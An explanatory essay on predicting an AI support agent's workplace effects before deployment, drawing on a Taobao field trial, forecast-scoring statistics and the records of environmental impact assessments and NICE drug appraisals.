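# Forecasting an AI system's workplace effects before it is deployed

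## What a forecast must do before it can decide a deployment

An AI system can change how fast and how well people work, what their jobs consist of, and how many of them their employer keeps. An *advance assessment*, which officials also call an ex ante impact assessment, is a written prediction of a project's effects made before the project starts or wins approval. Some laws and proposals make the assessment a *gate*, meaning that a deployment may not start until an assessment has been made and accepted. Even an inaccurate assessment can be useful, because writing it makes a firm think about its plans, but an assessment used to stop a deployment must meet a higher standard.

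A firm with a large online support desk may want an AI agent to handle some customer chats while its staff supervise the agent and handle the rest, and it must predict the effects first. The e-commerce company Alibaba tried roughly this arrangement on its Taobao marketplace in August 2024, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the outcome in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up fewer than a tenth of all chats. Those chats were 16.8% shorter than the control group's, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week did not measurably change. The chats the agent didn't handle were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, apparently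 because workers could give them more attention. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster and quality was about the same.

An assessor who predicted "faster service, no change in quality" would have been right overall but wrong about the customers who dealt with the agent. An assessor who extrapolated from Alibaba's AI assistant for human support staff would have expected those customers' ratings to rise rather than fall, since *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customers rated the assisted service more highly. The worst results came where few people would have thought to look, in the 954 chats where the monitoring software detected a frustrated customer and called in the supervisor. Compared with similar chats in the control group, these ran 40.8% longer, their ratings were 0.93 points lower, and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points higher. Supervisors also wrote fewer messages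 after these takeovers than after other kinds. To foresee this, the firm would have had to predict how its own staff would behave when handed a frustrated customer, as well as how good the agent was.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step work with tools and limited supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products, that definitions vary. They look for a system that does most of its work without continuous human input, breaks a broad goal into steps, can act in the world as well as converse, and copes with loose instructions and new tasks. Alibaba's system was weak on the last of these, which makes it an easy case for a forecaster, because it did one job and the firm already measured that job's speed and quality. With a general-purpose agent, the assessor must first guess what the staff will use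 it for. Developers offer limited help with this. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products.

### Tasks, workers, organisation

Workplace effects fall into three levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Forecasts about tasks concern speed and quality. To confirm one, somebody has to measure the same kind of task with and without the system during the same weeks, and measure quality separately from speed. Alibaba did this, and its two measures of quality (ratings and repeat contacts) gave conflicting results. A high benchmark score doesn't provide this comparison. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that benchmark capability, time saved on tasks and value to the organisation need to be measured separately.

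Testing a forecast about workers' jobs, skills or conditions requires following the same people for long enough to see a change. For example, a forecast that support staff will lose skill would be supported if they became worse at handling cases without the agent, compared with colleagues who never had it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and Bogucka (2026) present a 15-category taxonomy of the risks of workplace agents and warn that over-reliance can erode skill and oversight even where the agent only assists. Mistaken actions by agents make up the largest share of their risk scenarios and include the most severe ones. These scenarios can help an assessor decide what to look for, but they don't show how often it will happen. Wang and colleagues also name skill erosion as a risk of turning staff into full-time supervisors, but a 17-day trial could not have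 detected it.

Nobody can forecast the effects of a job before it has been designed, and the employer may not yet know what the workers' role will be. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that in the workplaces it covers, managers often introduced AI for productivity or coordination, and the worker's role emerged only after deployment. That can leave workers answerable for AI outputs without the authority to do anything about them.

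Forecasts about the organisation concern how it is staffed and run. Checking them only against headcount on a stated date misses a good deal. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Only 21% said they had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Far more had frozen hiring (45%) or moved agents into other business units (39%), and 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts. A single audit a month after the cuts would have scored a forecast of savings as correct in firms that later reversed the cuts.

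### How to score a forecast

An *audit* compares what an assessment predicted with what later happened. There are several ways to make the comparison, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, ten firms each plan to give support chats to an AI agent. Their assessors predict how much staff time the agent will save and estimate the chance that the deployment will be harmful, meaning that the rate of repeat contacts rises by more than five percentage points within six months. All ten firms go ahead, and three of the deployments turn out to be harmful.

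| Deployment | Predicted time saved | Actual time saved | Stated chance of harm | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 18% | 10% | No |
| B | 28% | 22% | 60% | No |
| C | 26% | 6% | 60% | Yes |
| D | 24% | 20% | 10% | No |
| E | 20% | 16% | 10% | No |
| F | 18% | 4% | 60% | Yes |
| G | 16% | 12% | 60% | No |
| H | 14% | 10% | 10% | No |
| I | 12% | 3% | 10% | Yes |
| J | 10% | 9% | 10% | No |

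*Bias* is the average prediction minus the average outcome. The assessors predicted an average saving of 20% and the firms averaged 12%, so the forecasts were 8 percentage points too high. The *ratio of actual to predicted* expresses the same error as a proportion, here 12/20, or 0.6. It suits quantities such as cost or headcount, where projects differ greatly in size. A regulator could correct the next forecast by multiplying it by 0.6 if the ratio were steady, but here it ranges from 0.22 for F to 0.9 for J.

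*Rank correlation* measures whether the assessors put the projects in the right order, regardless of the size of the savings. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's rank by predicted saving and its rank by actual saving. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Here the squared differences for the ten projects add up to 62, which gives 0.62. So although these assessors were much too optimistic, they had a fair idea of which projects would save more. That would be enough for an inspector deciding where to look first, but not for a rule that depends on whether the saving exceeds a fixed figure.

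*Calibration* applies to forecasts stated as chances. In their paper *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain that the crudest test compares the average stated risk with the share of cases in which the event occurred. The ten stated chances average 30%, and three of the ten deployments proved harmful, so the forecasts pass. A stricter test checks whether, for example, about 10 in 100 cases given a 10% risk go wrong. Ten deployments are too few for this test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At a 30% rate of harm, that means following up about 670 deployments.

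Calibration matters when a forecast decides whether a deployment goes ahead, because the decision depends on whether the predicted risk crosses a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict heart disease and stroke in British patients. The models rank patients almost equally well, but one overstates the risk. With the cut-off for treatment at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 men in every 1,000 and the other selects 206. A regulator using a similarly inflated forecast of harm would stop nearly twice as many projects without being any better at telling good ones from bad.

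*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful deployments that the assessors flag, and *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that they clear. If a regulator blocks every deployment with a stated chance of harm of 50% or more, it stops B, C, F and G. These include two of the three harmful deployments, so sensitivity is 67%. Five of the seven harmless ones go through, so specificity is 71%. The regulator would thus allow one harmful deployment and block two harmless ones, even though the forecasts have perfect average calibration.

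Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In an example from *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), raising the cut-off on a screening measure for prostate cancer from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raises specificity from 16% to 57%. The paper also gives the formula for the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. This share depends on the *base rate*, which for a gate is the share of all proposed deployments that would turn out harmful. In the example gate, the base rate is 30% and half of the blocked projects would have been harmful. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 5%, only about one blocked project in nine would have been harmful.

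### Why forecasts are hard to score

This arithmetic assumes a complete table, but real records have gaps, and the gate itself causes some of them.

Many predictions are too vague to be wrong. "The agent may affect service quality in some cases" fits any outcome. "In the first month, ratings on the agent's chats will fall by 0.2 to 0.6 points relative to similar chats that staff handle" could be wrong, though Alibaba's data would have confirmed it. The second is an *auditable prediction*, meaning that it is precise enough, and enough later data exist, for somebody to find it right or wrong. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports that 44% of 865 predictions for 28 UK projects could not be audited, mainly because of missing data, vague wording and timing.

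Even a forecast with a number and a date can be ambiguous. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half the companies cutting customer-service staff over AI would rehire by 2027. By November, as Gibson reports, 21% of the leaders Gartner surveyed had cut staff because of AI and 7% had rehired, and a Gartner analyst took the early rehiring as support for the prediction. Seven out of 21 might be on course for half, given that another 11% planned to rehire. But the 7% had rehired after "previous reductions", which may not all have been because of AI, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. A forecaster who wants to be scored should fix the denominator and the closing date in advance, and leave the scoring to someone else.

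A second gap is that nobody sees what would have happened without the project. Support work at Taobao varies with the shopping calendar, reaching a million chats a day in big promotions, so a firm that compared the month before an agent arrived with the month after could easily credit the agent with changes caused by the end of a sale. Alibaba avoided this problem by using a control group that worked on the same days. Most employers will have no such group, especially for effects on the whole organisation, because they have no second organisation to compare it with. Designed studies can lose their comparison too. Salman and colleagues describe a follow-up by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to its trial of AI tools among software developers. The raw figures were consistent with a speed-up, but selective participation and unreliable records of working time ruled out a firm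 estimate of its size.

When a regulator blocks a deployment, no one can observe its effects, so no one learns whether the regulator was right to block it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem and gives the example of a lender who refuses a small loan and never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The 28 UK projects have the same problem because all of them had received planning permission.

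Blocking flagged deployments can severely distort the scores. If the regulator in the invented example had blocked B, C, F and G, the record would hold only the six deployments that the assessors had not flagged, one of which (I) was harmful. Measured sensitivity would be 0% and measured specificity 100%, when the true figures are 67% and 71%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors run the definitive test only on patients whose first test was positive, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. The distortion here is the opposite because a gate reveals outcomes only for the cases it clears.

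An auditor can calculate upper and lower limits for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 80% if all four blocked projects would have been harmful, and zero if none would have been. Specificity was 100% in the first case and 56% in the second. These ranges are too wide to judge a gate by. D'Amour, explaining work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that they narrow when two decision processes of different strictness run side by side on randomly assigned cases, because the looser one reveals outcomes that the stricter one would have hidden. To do this, a regulator would have to let some flagged projects go ahead, chosen at random and probably on a small scale, and accept that some will do harm.

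### Where to look for a track record

Approval requirements for workplace AI are too new to have much of a record, so the evidence has to come from fields that have required predictions before approval for years. The oldest is environmental review, which began in the United States in 1970. In Australia, according to ANAO, the national audit office, developers and others have referred 6,253 projects under the main environmental statute, and 1,846 of these were significant enough to need assessment and approval. EIANZ's *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, notes that the predictions can settle whether a project proceeds, and that only a handful of studies have tried to verify them. Drug appraisal, in which a health system decides whether to pay for a treatment, has been done in England since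 1999 by the body now called NICE. Its numerical forecasts of how many patients will use a drug and what it will cost are similar to forecasts of how staff will take up an AI tool. Since 2018, European Union privacy law has required organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin. This is the weakest check of the three, because the organisation that writes the assessment usually also accepts it, but its subject is the closest to workplace AI. An employer that plans to monitor its staff with software may already have to write such an assessment.

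## What environmental reviews predicted and what happened

More than 190 countries have some form of law on environmental impact assessment, according to *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2026). An assessment's main product is the environmental impact statement, a document of hundreds and sometimes tens of thousands of pages that predicts how a project such as a mine, road or wind farm will affect its surroundings. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, Queensland and British Columbia, and found that the procedure was much the same in all of them.

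Review writers first choose which effects to study, over what area and for how many years, a step called scoping. They record a baseline, the state of the place before anyone builds, and predict how the project will change it, alone and in combination with other projects. Then they propose mitigation, measures to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm, and estimate the residual effects that would remain with those measures in place. Finally, they judge which residual effects are "significant", and officials weigh these against the benefits of the development. Singh and colleagues found that the writers judged few effects significant in any of the seven jurisdictions. The writers mostly relied on professional judgement and explained little of their reasoning.

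The developer often pays for the predictions. Mining companies in British Columbia hire consultants to do the assessment, according to *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), an audit of the province's mines by Collard, Dempsey, Al Bouchi and Bawaan. In the United States, the federal agency that has to approve the project is responsible for preparing the environmental impact statement.

### Can a bad prediction stop a project?

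Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a forecast of serious harm cannot by itself stop a project. The agency must study the effects and consider less damaging alternatives, but it may then approve the project anyway. Opponents have therefore asked courts to overturn approvals on the grounds that the study left something out. The Supreme Court has never ruled in their favour, as the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out, but some lower courts have. Cato, a libertarian think tank that welcomes the Supreme Court's latest ruling, complains that those courts turned a procedural duty into a tool for defeating infrastructure.

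That ruling, in May 2025, made such challenges harder still, so an agency can now leave more out of a forecast with less risk to the project. The case concerned a new 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the federal board that authorised the line for analysing it too narrowly, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. The justices held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these cases, and that the board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Even when a court sends back a defective study, the approval may sometimes stand in the meantime, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme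 Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*.

Other laws can still make a project's approval depend on its forecast. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) point out in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* that, with certain exceptions, regulators could not approve a US metal mine unless its environmental impact statement predicted acceptable water quality. Nearly all the statements they studied did.

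Elsewhere the assessment often directly affects whether a project gets a permit. Authorities in southern Spain refused 33 of 53 proposed wind-farm sites after bird surveys. Under UK rules, planners should refuse permission if a developer cannot avoid, adequately mitigate or, as a last resort, compensate for significant harm. Mines in British Columbia need a certificate, but refusals are rarer there. From 1995 to 2022 the province approved about 30 mines, while it or the federal government turned down five. The accuracy of the forecast would matter far more under a workplace rule based on the Spanish model than under one based on the US model, which would require an employer to write a forecast but leave it free to go ahead.

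### Three national audits

Three national audits give very different impressions of how good the forecasts are. The US audit, published in 1987, covered 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 impact statements. Relatively few forecasts proved wrong, and the auditor found even fewer unanticipated effects. Yet only 30% of the effects were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because their wording was vague.

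A 1991 Australian audit covered only testable, numerical predictions about critical effects. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This figure is the average closeness of the predictions to the actual results, not the share that came true. If accuracy means the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger, the two typically differed by a factor of a little over two. Average accuracy was 33% where the effect was worse than predicted and 53% where it was as severe as predicted or milder. That difference is a problem for a review used to approve or block projects, because underestimates of harm let damaging projects through.

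The UK figures look much better. For *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, the auditors combined site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 predictions they could audit, they judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate, and they came across only six effects that nobody had predicted. But the 383 make up only 44% of all 865 predictions in the sample. (It is a coincidence that the Australian average is also 44%.)

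These results don't contradict each other, because the auditors measured different things. Suppose the statement for a quarry makes four predictions. The first is that wildlife may suffer some disturbance. The second is that nobody at the nearest house will complain of noise, and nobody does. The third is that the quarry will send out 40 lorries a day, and it sends out 44. The fourth is that dust will settle at 10 units a month, and it settles at 30.

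An auditor using the US approach would call two of the four predictions about the quarry clearly close (50%), one accurate because it is vague, and one wrong. Under the UK approach, the auditor would exclude the wildlife prediction as unauditable and find two of the remaining three accurate or nearly so (67%). Under the Australian approach, only the lorry and dust predictions would count, and their scores of 91% and 33% average 62%.

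These numbers don't measure whether the most important predictions were right. The UK projects averaged 31 predictions each, but a decision to refuse a project may depend on one or two. A statement could be right about traffic, noise and lighting, fail to predict that a stream would be poisoned, and still score above 90%.

### Birds and bats at wind farms

Wind farms allow a sharper test, because assessors predict the same kind of harm at many sites and observers can later count the dead birds. *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, by Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, reports such a test around Tarifa, which lies on a major migration route beside the Strait of Gibraltar. In 1999 and 2000 observers spent more than 7,200 hours at the 53 proposed sites and counted about 291,000 birds. The planning authorities used these counts, the distance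 to nests and the presence of vulnerable species to sort the sites into three classes of risk. Most of the 20 sites they licensed were in the lowest class. The farms started up between 2005 and 2008, and trained observers then searched around all 252 turbines every day. They found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures.

The surveys done before construction barely predicted where birds would die. The number of birds seen per hour explained 0.04% of the variation in deaths per turbine. The rank correlation between the two was −0.12 for all birds and −0.38 for birds of prey. If anything, more birds of prey died at wind farms where observers had seen fewer of them, but with 20 farms neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Counts of single species predicted deaths better, with correlations of 0.44 for vultures and 0.40 for kestrels, both just short of statistical significance.

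The selective labels problem may apply here too, because the correlation might look stronger if the refused sites also had turbines. Ferrer and colleagues rejected this explanation for two reasons. Vulture counts at licensed and refused sites overlapped heavily, and the licensed farms killed 1.33 birds per turbine per year, one of the highest rates on record. The death rate is good evidence that the authorities were wrong to think the licensed sites safe. The overlap is less convincing, because observers had seen other birds of prey about twice as often at the refused sites (7.9 an hour against 3.8), so turbines there might have killed even more birds. The refusals may therefore have prevented some deaths, but the surveys gave no usable ranking of the licensed sites.

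The predictions were off partly because assessors studied whole sites, before anyone had settled where each turbine would stand. Soaring birds follow wind currents shaped by the terrain, so a badly placed turbine can be deadly even where few birds pass. Deaths varied more between turbines on the same farm than between farms. For birds of prey, the standard deviation was 213% of the mean among turbines and 102% among farms. Some of the variation among turbines is chance, because a typical turbine kills only about one bird a year. An assessor of the Alibaba support desk could have made a similar mistake by predicting only an average for the whole desk, which would have hidden the harm to frustrated customers.

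The record for bats is only slightly better. Lintott, Richardson and colleagues, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, searched for dead bats at 46 UK wind farms and obtained the ecological assessments for 29 of them. The correlation between these sites' rankings by the risk assessors had perceived and by monthly deaths was 0.36, on the edge of statistical significance. Assessors had cleared 18 of the 29 sites, either because they thought a field survey unnecessary or because they expected no significant effect. Half of the cleared sites had casualties, at rates of one to 64 a month between July and October. The lowest of these rates may be compatible with "no significant effect", but the highest is hard to reconcile with it. Where assessors had identified a significant risk, the developers' mitigation did not remove it, and one of these sites had the highest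 death rate of all.

Lintott and colleagues could not tell whether the surveyors had looked too little or the bats had changed their behaviour once the turbines were up. To find out, Richardson, Lintott and colleagues (2021), in *Peaks in bat activity at turbines*, placed two sound detectors at each of 23 British wind farms, one at a turbine and another in similar habitat as far from the turbines as the landowner's boundary allowed. Over 433 paired nights, common pipistrelles, which account for more than half of the bats killed at turbines in Europe, were 37% more active at the turbines than at the control points. Soprano pipistrelles, a closely related species, showed no reliable difference. Sound recordings can't show whether more bats came or the same bats stayed longer, but either would mean that bats spent more time near the blades.

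If turbines attract bats, a survey done before construction measures behaviour that the turbines will change. Richardson and colleagues conclude that longer, more expensive surveys are unlikely to give better forecasts, and they recommend limiting blade rotation at times of high risk. They compared sites with and without turbines after construction, rather than the same site before and after, so the turbine sites may always have had more bat activity, despite the careful matching. An earlier study found fewer common pipistrelles near turbines, though its detectors were along hedgerows, which the species prefers. Attraction is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failed forecasts. The same problem would arise with an AI agent if staff worked differently because it was there, since a study of their work before deployment could not record that change.

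### Promised remedies at US mines

Kuipers and colleagues studied 25 of the 183 major US metal mines that had operated since 1975, choosing them partly because their water data were easy to obtain. Impact statements for these mines can forecast both the potential effect on water without mitigation and the predicted effect with it. Comparing both forecasts with the outcome shows where the errors arose.

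Mining pushed surface water past legal standards or permit limits at 15 of the 25 mines. The statements had forecast a low impact at four of these 15 without mitigation and at 11 with it. Only the statement for the McLaughlin mine in California correctly forecast problems even with mitigation. The pattern was similar for groundwater, where mining caused breaches at 13 mines. The statements had forecast a low impact at two of these without mitigation and at ten with it.

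The writers thus knew more about the hazard than their final forecasts showed, and most of the error came from assuming that the remedies would work. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a more recent sample, where writers often called mitigation effective without justifying the claim, or promised it only "where feasible". The approval rule makes this worse, because a developer whose mine can't open without a forecast of clean water has a strong incentive to keep adding proposed remedies until the forecast meets the standard. An employer who needs approval to deploy an AI agent could do the same by promising that staff will supervise it.

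A crude two-item checklist would have predicted pollution better than the final forecasts did. Thirteen of the mines were close to surface water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to produce acid or leach contaminants. Eleven of those 13 breached surface water standards, compared with four of the other 12. The checklist would have flagged 11 of the 15 polluting mines, while the forecasts with mitigation flagged one. This comparison unfairly favors the checklist, because Kuipers and colleagues used the highest hazard rating in any statement for each mine, and some statements were written after the water had deteriorated. The campaign group Earthworks also supported the study's publication, and it would be good to see the study repeated. But the gap is so wide that hindsight would have to explain a great deal of it to change the conclusion.

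### Promised jobs in British Columbia

Environmental reviews also contain predictions similar to workplace forecasts, because developers promise jobs and officials weigh them against the damage. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) used company accounts and other public documents to audit three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou. The mines produced 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast corporate tax.

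CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis* reports the industry's objections. The province's mining association called the audit, which covered 1999 to 2019, outdated because companies had left coal in the ground when prices were low and dug it up later. Conuma, which now runs the three mines, accepted the numbers but said that a jump in prices in 2021 should have closed much of the gap. By 2023 it had 1,073 workers, up from 802 in 2020. This defence is reasonable if a mine should be judged over its whole life. But the forecast also gave dates, and it got those wrong, which matters because a job that arrives ten years late may go to somebody else.

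*Does regulation delay mines?* extends the audit to 27 mines that won approval and were due to open by 2022. Thirteen have never operated. Employment data were sufficient for 17 mines, which on average delivered 12% of the forecast jobs. This average overrepresents mines that never opened. All 13 are among the 17 because their employment is known to be zero, whereas working mines don't have to publish employment figures and rarely do.

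Four mines that did operate and had enough data provided an average of 53% of their forecast jobs, ranging from none at Swamp Point, a gravel project, to 111% at Mt. Milligan, a copper and gold mine. That average gives Swamp Point's 50 forecast jobs the same weight as Mt. Milligan's 400. Combined, the four mines were forecast to provide 853 jobs and provided 704, or 83%. Four mines are too few for a firm conclusion, and the three coal mines did worse, but the larger errors seem to have been in predicting whether and when a mine would run, rather than how many people it would need once running.

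| Mine | Forecast jobs per year | Actual jobs per year | Actual as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Milligan | 400 | 443 | 111% |
| Red Chris | 293 | 240 | 82% |
| Willow Creek | 110 | 21 | 19% |
| Swamp Point | 50 | 0 | 0% |

No standard discount would have corrected these four forecasts. The result for Willow Creek also depends on the auditors' decision to count nothing after 2013, when the mine was originally due to close. It opened seven years late and was still working in 2024. Auditors of AI deployments will likewise have to decide how to count projects that start late and those that firms get approved and then abandon.

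The forecasts went wrong largely for reasons outside the mines. Companies most often blamed commodity prices and other economic conditions for delays, and cited regulation in only three of the 20 cases where a mine opened late or not at all. Eleven of the 27 mines have closed temporarily, for an average of nine years. The assessments seldom allowed for any of this. Complaints from the 12 specialists interviewed for *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) included optimism bias, single figures where a range was needed, and counts of gross benefits that left out subsidies and costs to the community. The brief recommends that forecasters use the record of similar mines already open as well as models. Employers introducing AI agents would have a much shorter record to use.

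### Who goes back to check

Specialists use the term "follow-up" for monitoring and evaluating a project's effects after its assessment. In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues call it essential and note that official practice is often criticized for largely neglecting it. Academics have audited predictions for decades, but as research outside the formal process, and each study uses a different method.

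The audits show how rarely predictions are checked against outcomes. Ferrer and colleagues found no earlier comparison of predicted and actual bird deaths at wind farms, even though several countries were using such predictions to accept or reject sites. Kuipers and colleagues spent about 16 months requesting documents and obtained them for only 71 of the 137 major mines that came under the US Act. In British Columbia, the auditors could make only 55 of the 81 comparisons needed to check production, jobs and tax at all 27 mines. Al Bouchi and colleagues report that no provincial agency is responsible for comparing promised benefits with actual ones. They name the Canadian territory of Nunavut as a rare place that tracks the social and economic effects of its mines over time.

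British Columbia's assessment office told reporters in 2023 that, under rules in force since December 2019, developers must disclose possible overestimates and shortfalls during the assessment. That might make developers more candid in their forecasts, but it doesn't require anyone to count the jobs afterwards. At that time, no project had yet passed under the new rules.

Retief and colleagues' January 2026 review covers the practice and effectiveness of environmental assessment in general and does not score predictions. They count legal frameworks and mature institutions among its strengths, and poor follow-up, limited involvement of the people affected and political interference among its weaknesses. They also see pressure to streamline the process as a threat. Canada's federal government has set aside money to speed up its project reviews, and *Does regulation delay mines?* found nothing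 in its recent reforms, or in the province's, that would make mining companies report whether the promised benefits arrived.

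## Drug appraisal: predicting benefit, use and cost

Forecasts about drugs are easier to check than forecasts about mines or wind farms, because clinical trials often continue after the appraisal decision and health services record what they buy. Appraising a new drug requires forecasting how much longer and better patients will live if they take it, as well as how many will take it and what that will cost. Researchers have checked both kinds of forecast and found those of use and cost much less accurate.

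### From a trial to a lifetime

NICE decides whether the health service in England should pay for a drug, while a separate regulator judges whether the drug is safe and effective. The manufacturer sends NICE its trial results and an economic model, an independent group reviews them critically, and a committee makes the decision. The committee's main measure is the *cost per QALY*, the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra quality-adjusted life years it gives compared with existing care. A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life weighted for health, so a year at 70% of full health counts as 0.7. In 2024 NICE normally accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In the 2010s it could accept up to about £50,000 per QALY for patients near the end of life.

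Survival is often the hardest number to estimate. NICE tries to decide on a drug soon after it is licensed, when many of the patients in the trial are still alive, but its committee needs the mean survival over patients' whole lives (Latimer and Adler, 2022, *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*). On a graph of the share of patients still alive over time, this mean is the area under the curve. If 80% of patients are alive throughout a given year, that year adds 0.8 years to the mean. The gain in mean survival from a drug is the area between its curve and the curve for existing treatment.

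Analysts fit a mathematical formula to the trial data and use it to extend the survival curve past the end of the trial. The choice of formula is an assumption about how the risk of death changes over time. The risk stays constant in an exponential curve, and in others it rises, falls, or changes direction once.

An invented three-year trial shows how much this choice can matter. The share of patients alive after *t* years, S(t), is e^(−t/3) on the existing treatment. Two formulas fit the results for the new drug. Curve A is exponential, S(t) = e^(−t/5), with a constant 18% risk of death each year. Curve B is log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/3.61)^1.2), and its annual risk falls to about 9% by the tenth year.

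| | Existing treatment | New drug, curve A | New drug, curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after 1 year | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| Alive after 2 years | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| Alive after 3 years (trial ends) | 37% | 55% | 56% |
| Alive after 10 years | 4% | 14% | 23% |
| Alive after 20 years | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Mean survival over 20 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years | 6.3 years |

Within the trial, patients on the new drug gain about four months whichever curve the analysts choose. Over 20 years, the gain is 1.9 years with curve A and 3.3 years with curve B. If each extra year counts as 0.7 QALYs and the drug costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost per QALY is about £45,000 with curve A and £26,000 with curve B, before applying NICE's 3.5% annual discount to future costs and benefits. A committee would probably refuse the drug under curve A and approve it under curve B, but the trial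 data can't show which curve is right.

When NICE appraised pembrolizumab for a cancer of the oesophagus, the committee found four ways of extending the survival curve credible. According to Latimer and Adler, the gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per patient, and the cost per QALY was twice as high under the least optimistic curve as under the most optimistic. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, estimates of the share of patients who would be cured differed by 35 percentage points between models. The committee preferred a lower share than the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer's model predicted more cures than there were patients still free of relapse or other setbacks in the trials. Analysts can also compare a curve with patient registries, death rates in the general population and doctors' opinions. These checks can rule out absurd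 curves but may leave several plausible ones.

### How survival forecasts held up

The most direct audit covers immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack cancer. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) compares the survival curves from NICE appraisals with later results from the same trials. Ten appraisals had survival data at the start, and the later results added 18 months of follow-up on average. Halfway through the added follow-up, the manufacturers' curves put survival 1.9 percentage points too low on average. Seven were too low and three too high, and the biggest miss was 9.2 points. The review groups' preferred curves reached far enough to compare in five cases, and all five were too low, by 2.7 points on average. The worst forecast overall came from an eleventh appraisal, in which the manufacturer had no survival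 data when it applied.

This record is much better than that of the bird surveys at wind farms, but the test was easy. It covered only nine months, while the decision depends on patients' whole lifetimes. In the invented trial, curves A and B are less than two percentage points apart nine months after the trial ends, although curve B gives a lifetime gain more than 70% larger. An audit at that point could have passed both. The immunotherapy audit also checked only the new drug's curve, but the gain depends on the existing treatment's curve too.

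Longer follow-up can overturn an appraisal's result. In *Prevalence of immature survival data for anti-cancer drugs*, Tai et al. (2021) rebuilt the economic model from NICE's appraisal of olaparib for women with relapsed ovarian cancer and a BRCA gene mutation. They ran it first on the data the committee had seen, with three years of follow-up, and then on data with more than six. The estimated gain rose from 0.36 to 0.80 QALYs, and the cost per QALY fell from £101,467 to £45,787. The survival curves for olaparib and placebo had come together shortly before the first set of data closed, so the models projected little lasting benefit, but the curves later separated again.

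On the early data, different formulas put the cost per QALY anywhere from £61,684 to £280,487, so even the lowest result was well above the later estimate. However, a wider statistical analysis gave olaparib an 18% chance of costing less than £50,000 per QALY, which rose to 56% with the later data.

NICE had approved olaparib only for a smaller group of patients at a later stage of treatment. With the later data, it might have approved the drug for more patients, but only under the higher end-of-life limit, because £45,787 is still above the usual £30,000 limit. Tai and colleagues chose this appraisal because its early data were limited and much fuller data followed, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

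Cancer drug appraisals increasingly rely on survival data that reviewers call *immature*, meaning that too few patients have died to give a reliable curve. In practice, this usually means that fewer than half have died. Tai and colleagues found that 20 of 49 cancer appraisals published between 2015 and 2017 (41%) relied on immature data. Gibbons and Latimer (2024), in *Prevalence of immature survival data for anti-cancer drugs*, repeated the count for 2018 to mid-2022 and found 57 of 102 (56%). On average, only a quarter of the patients in these 57 appraisals had died.

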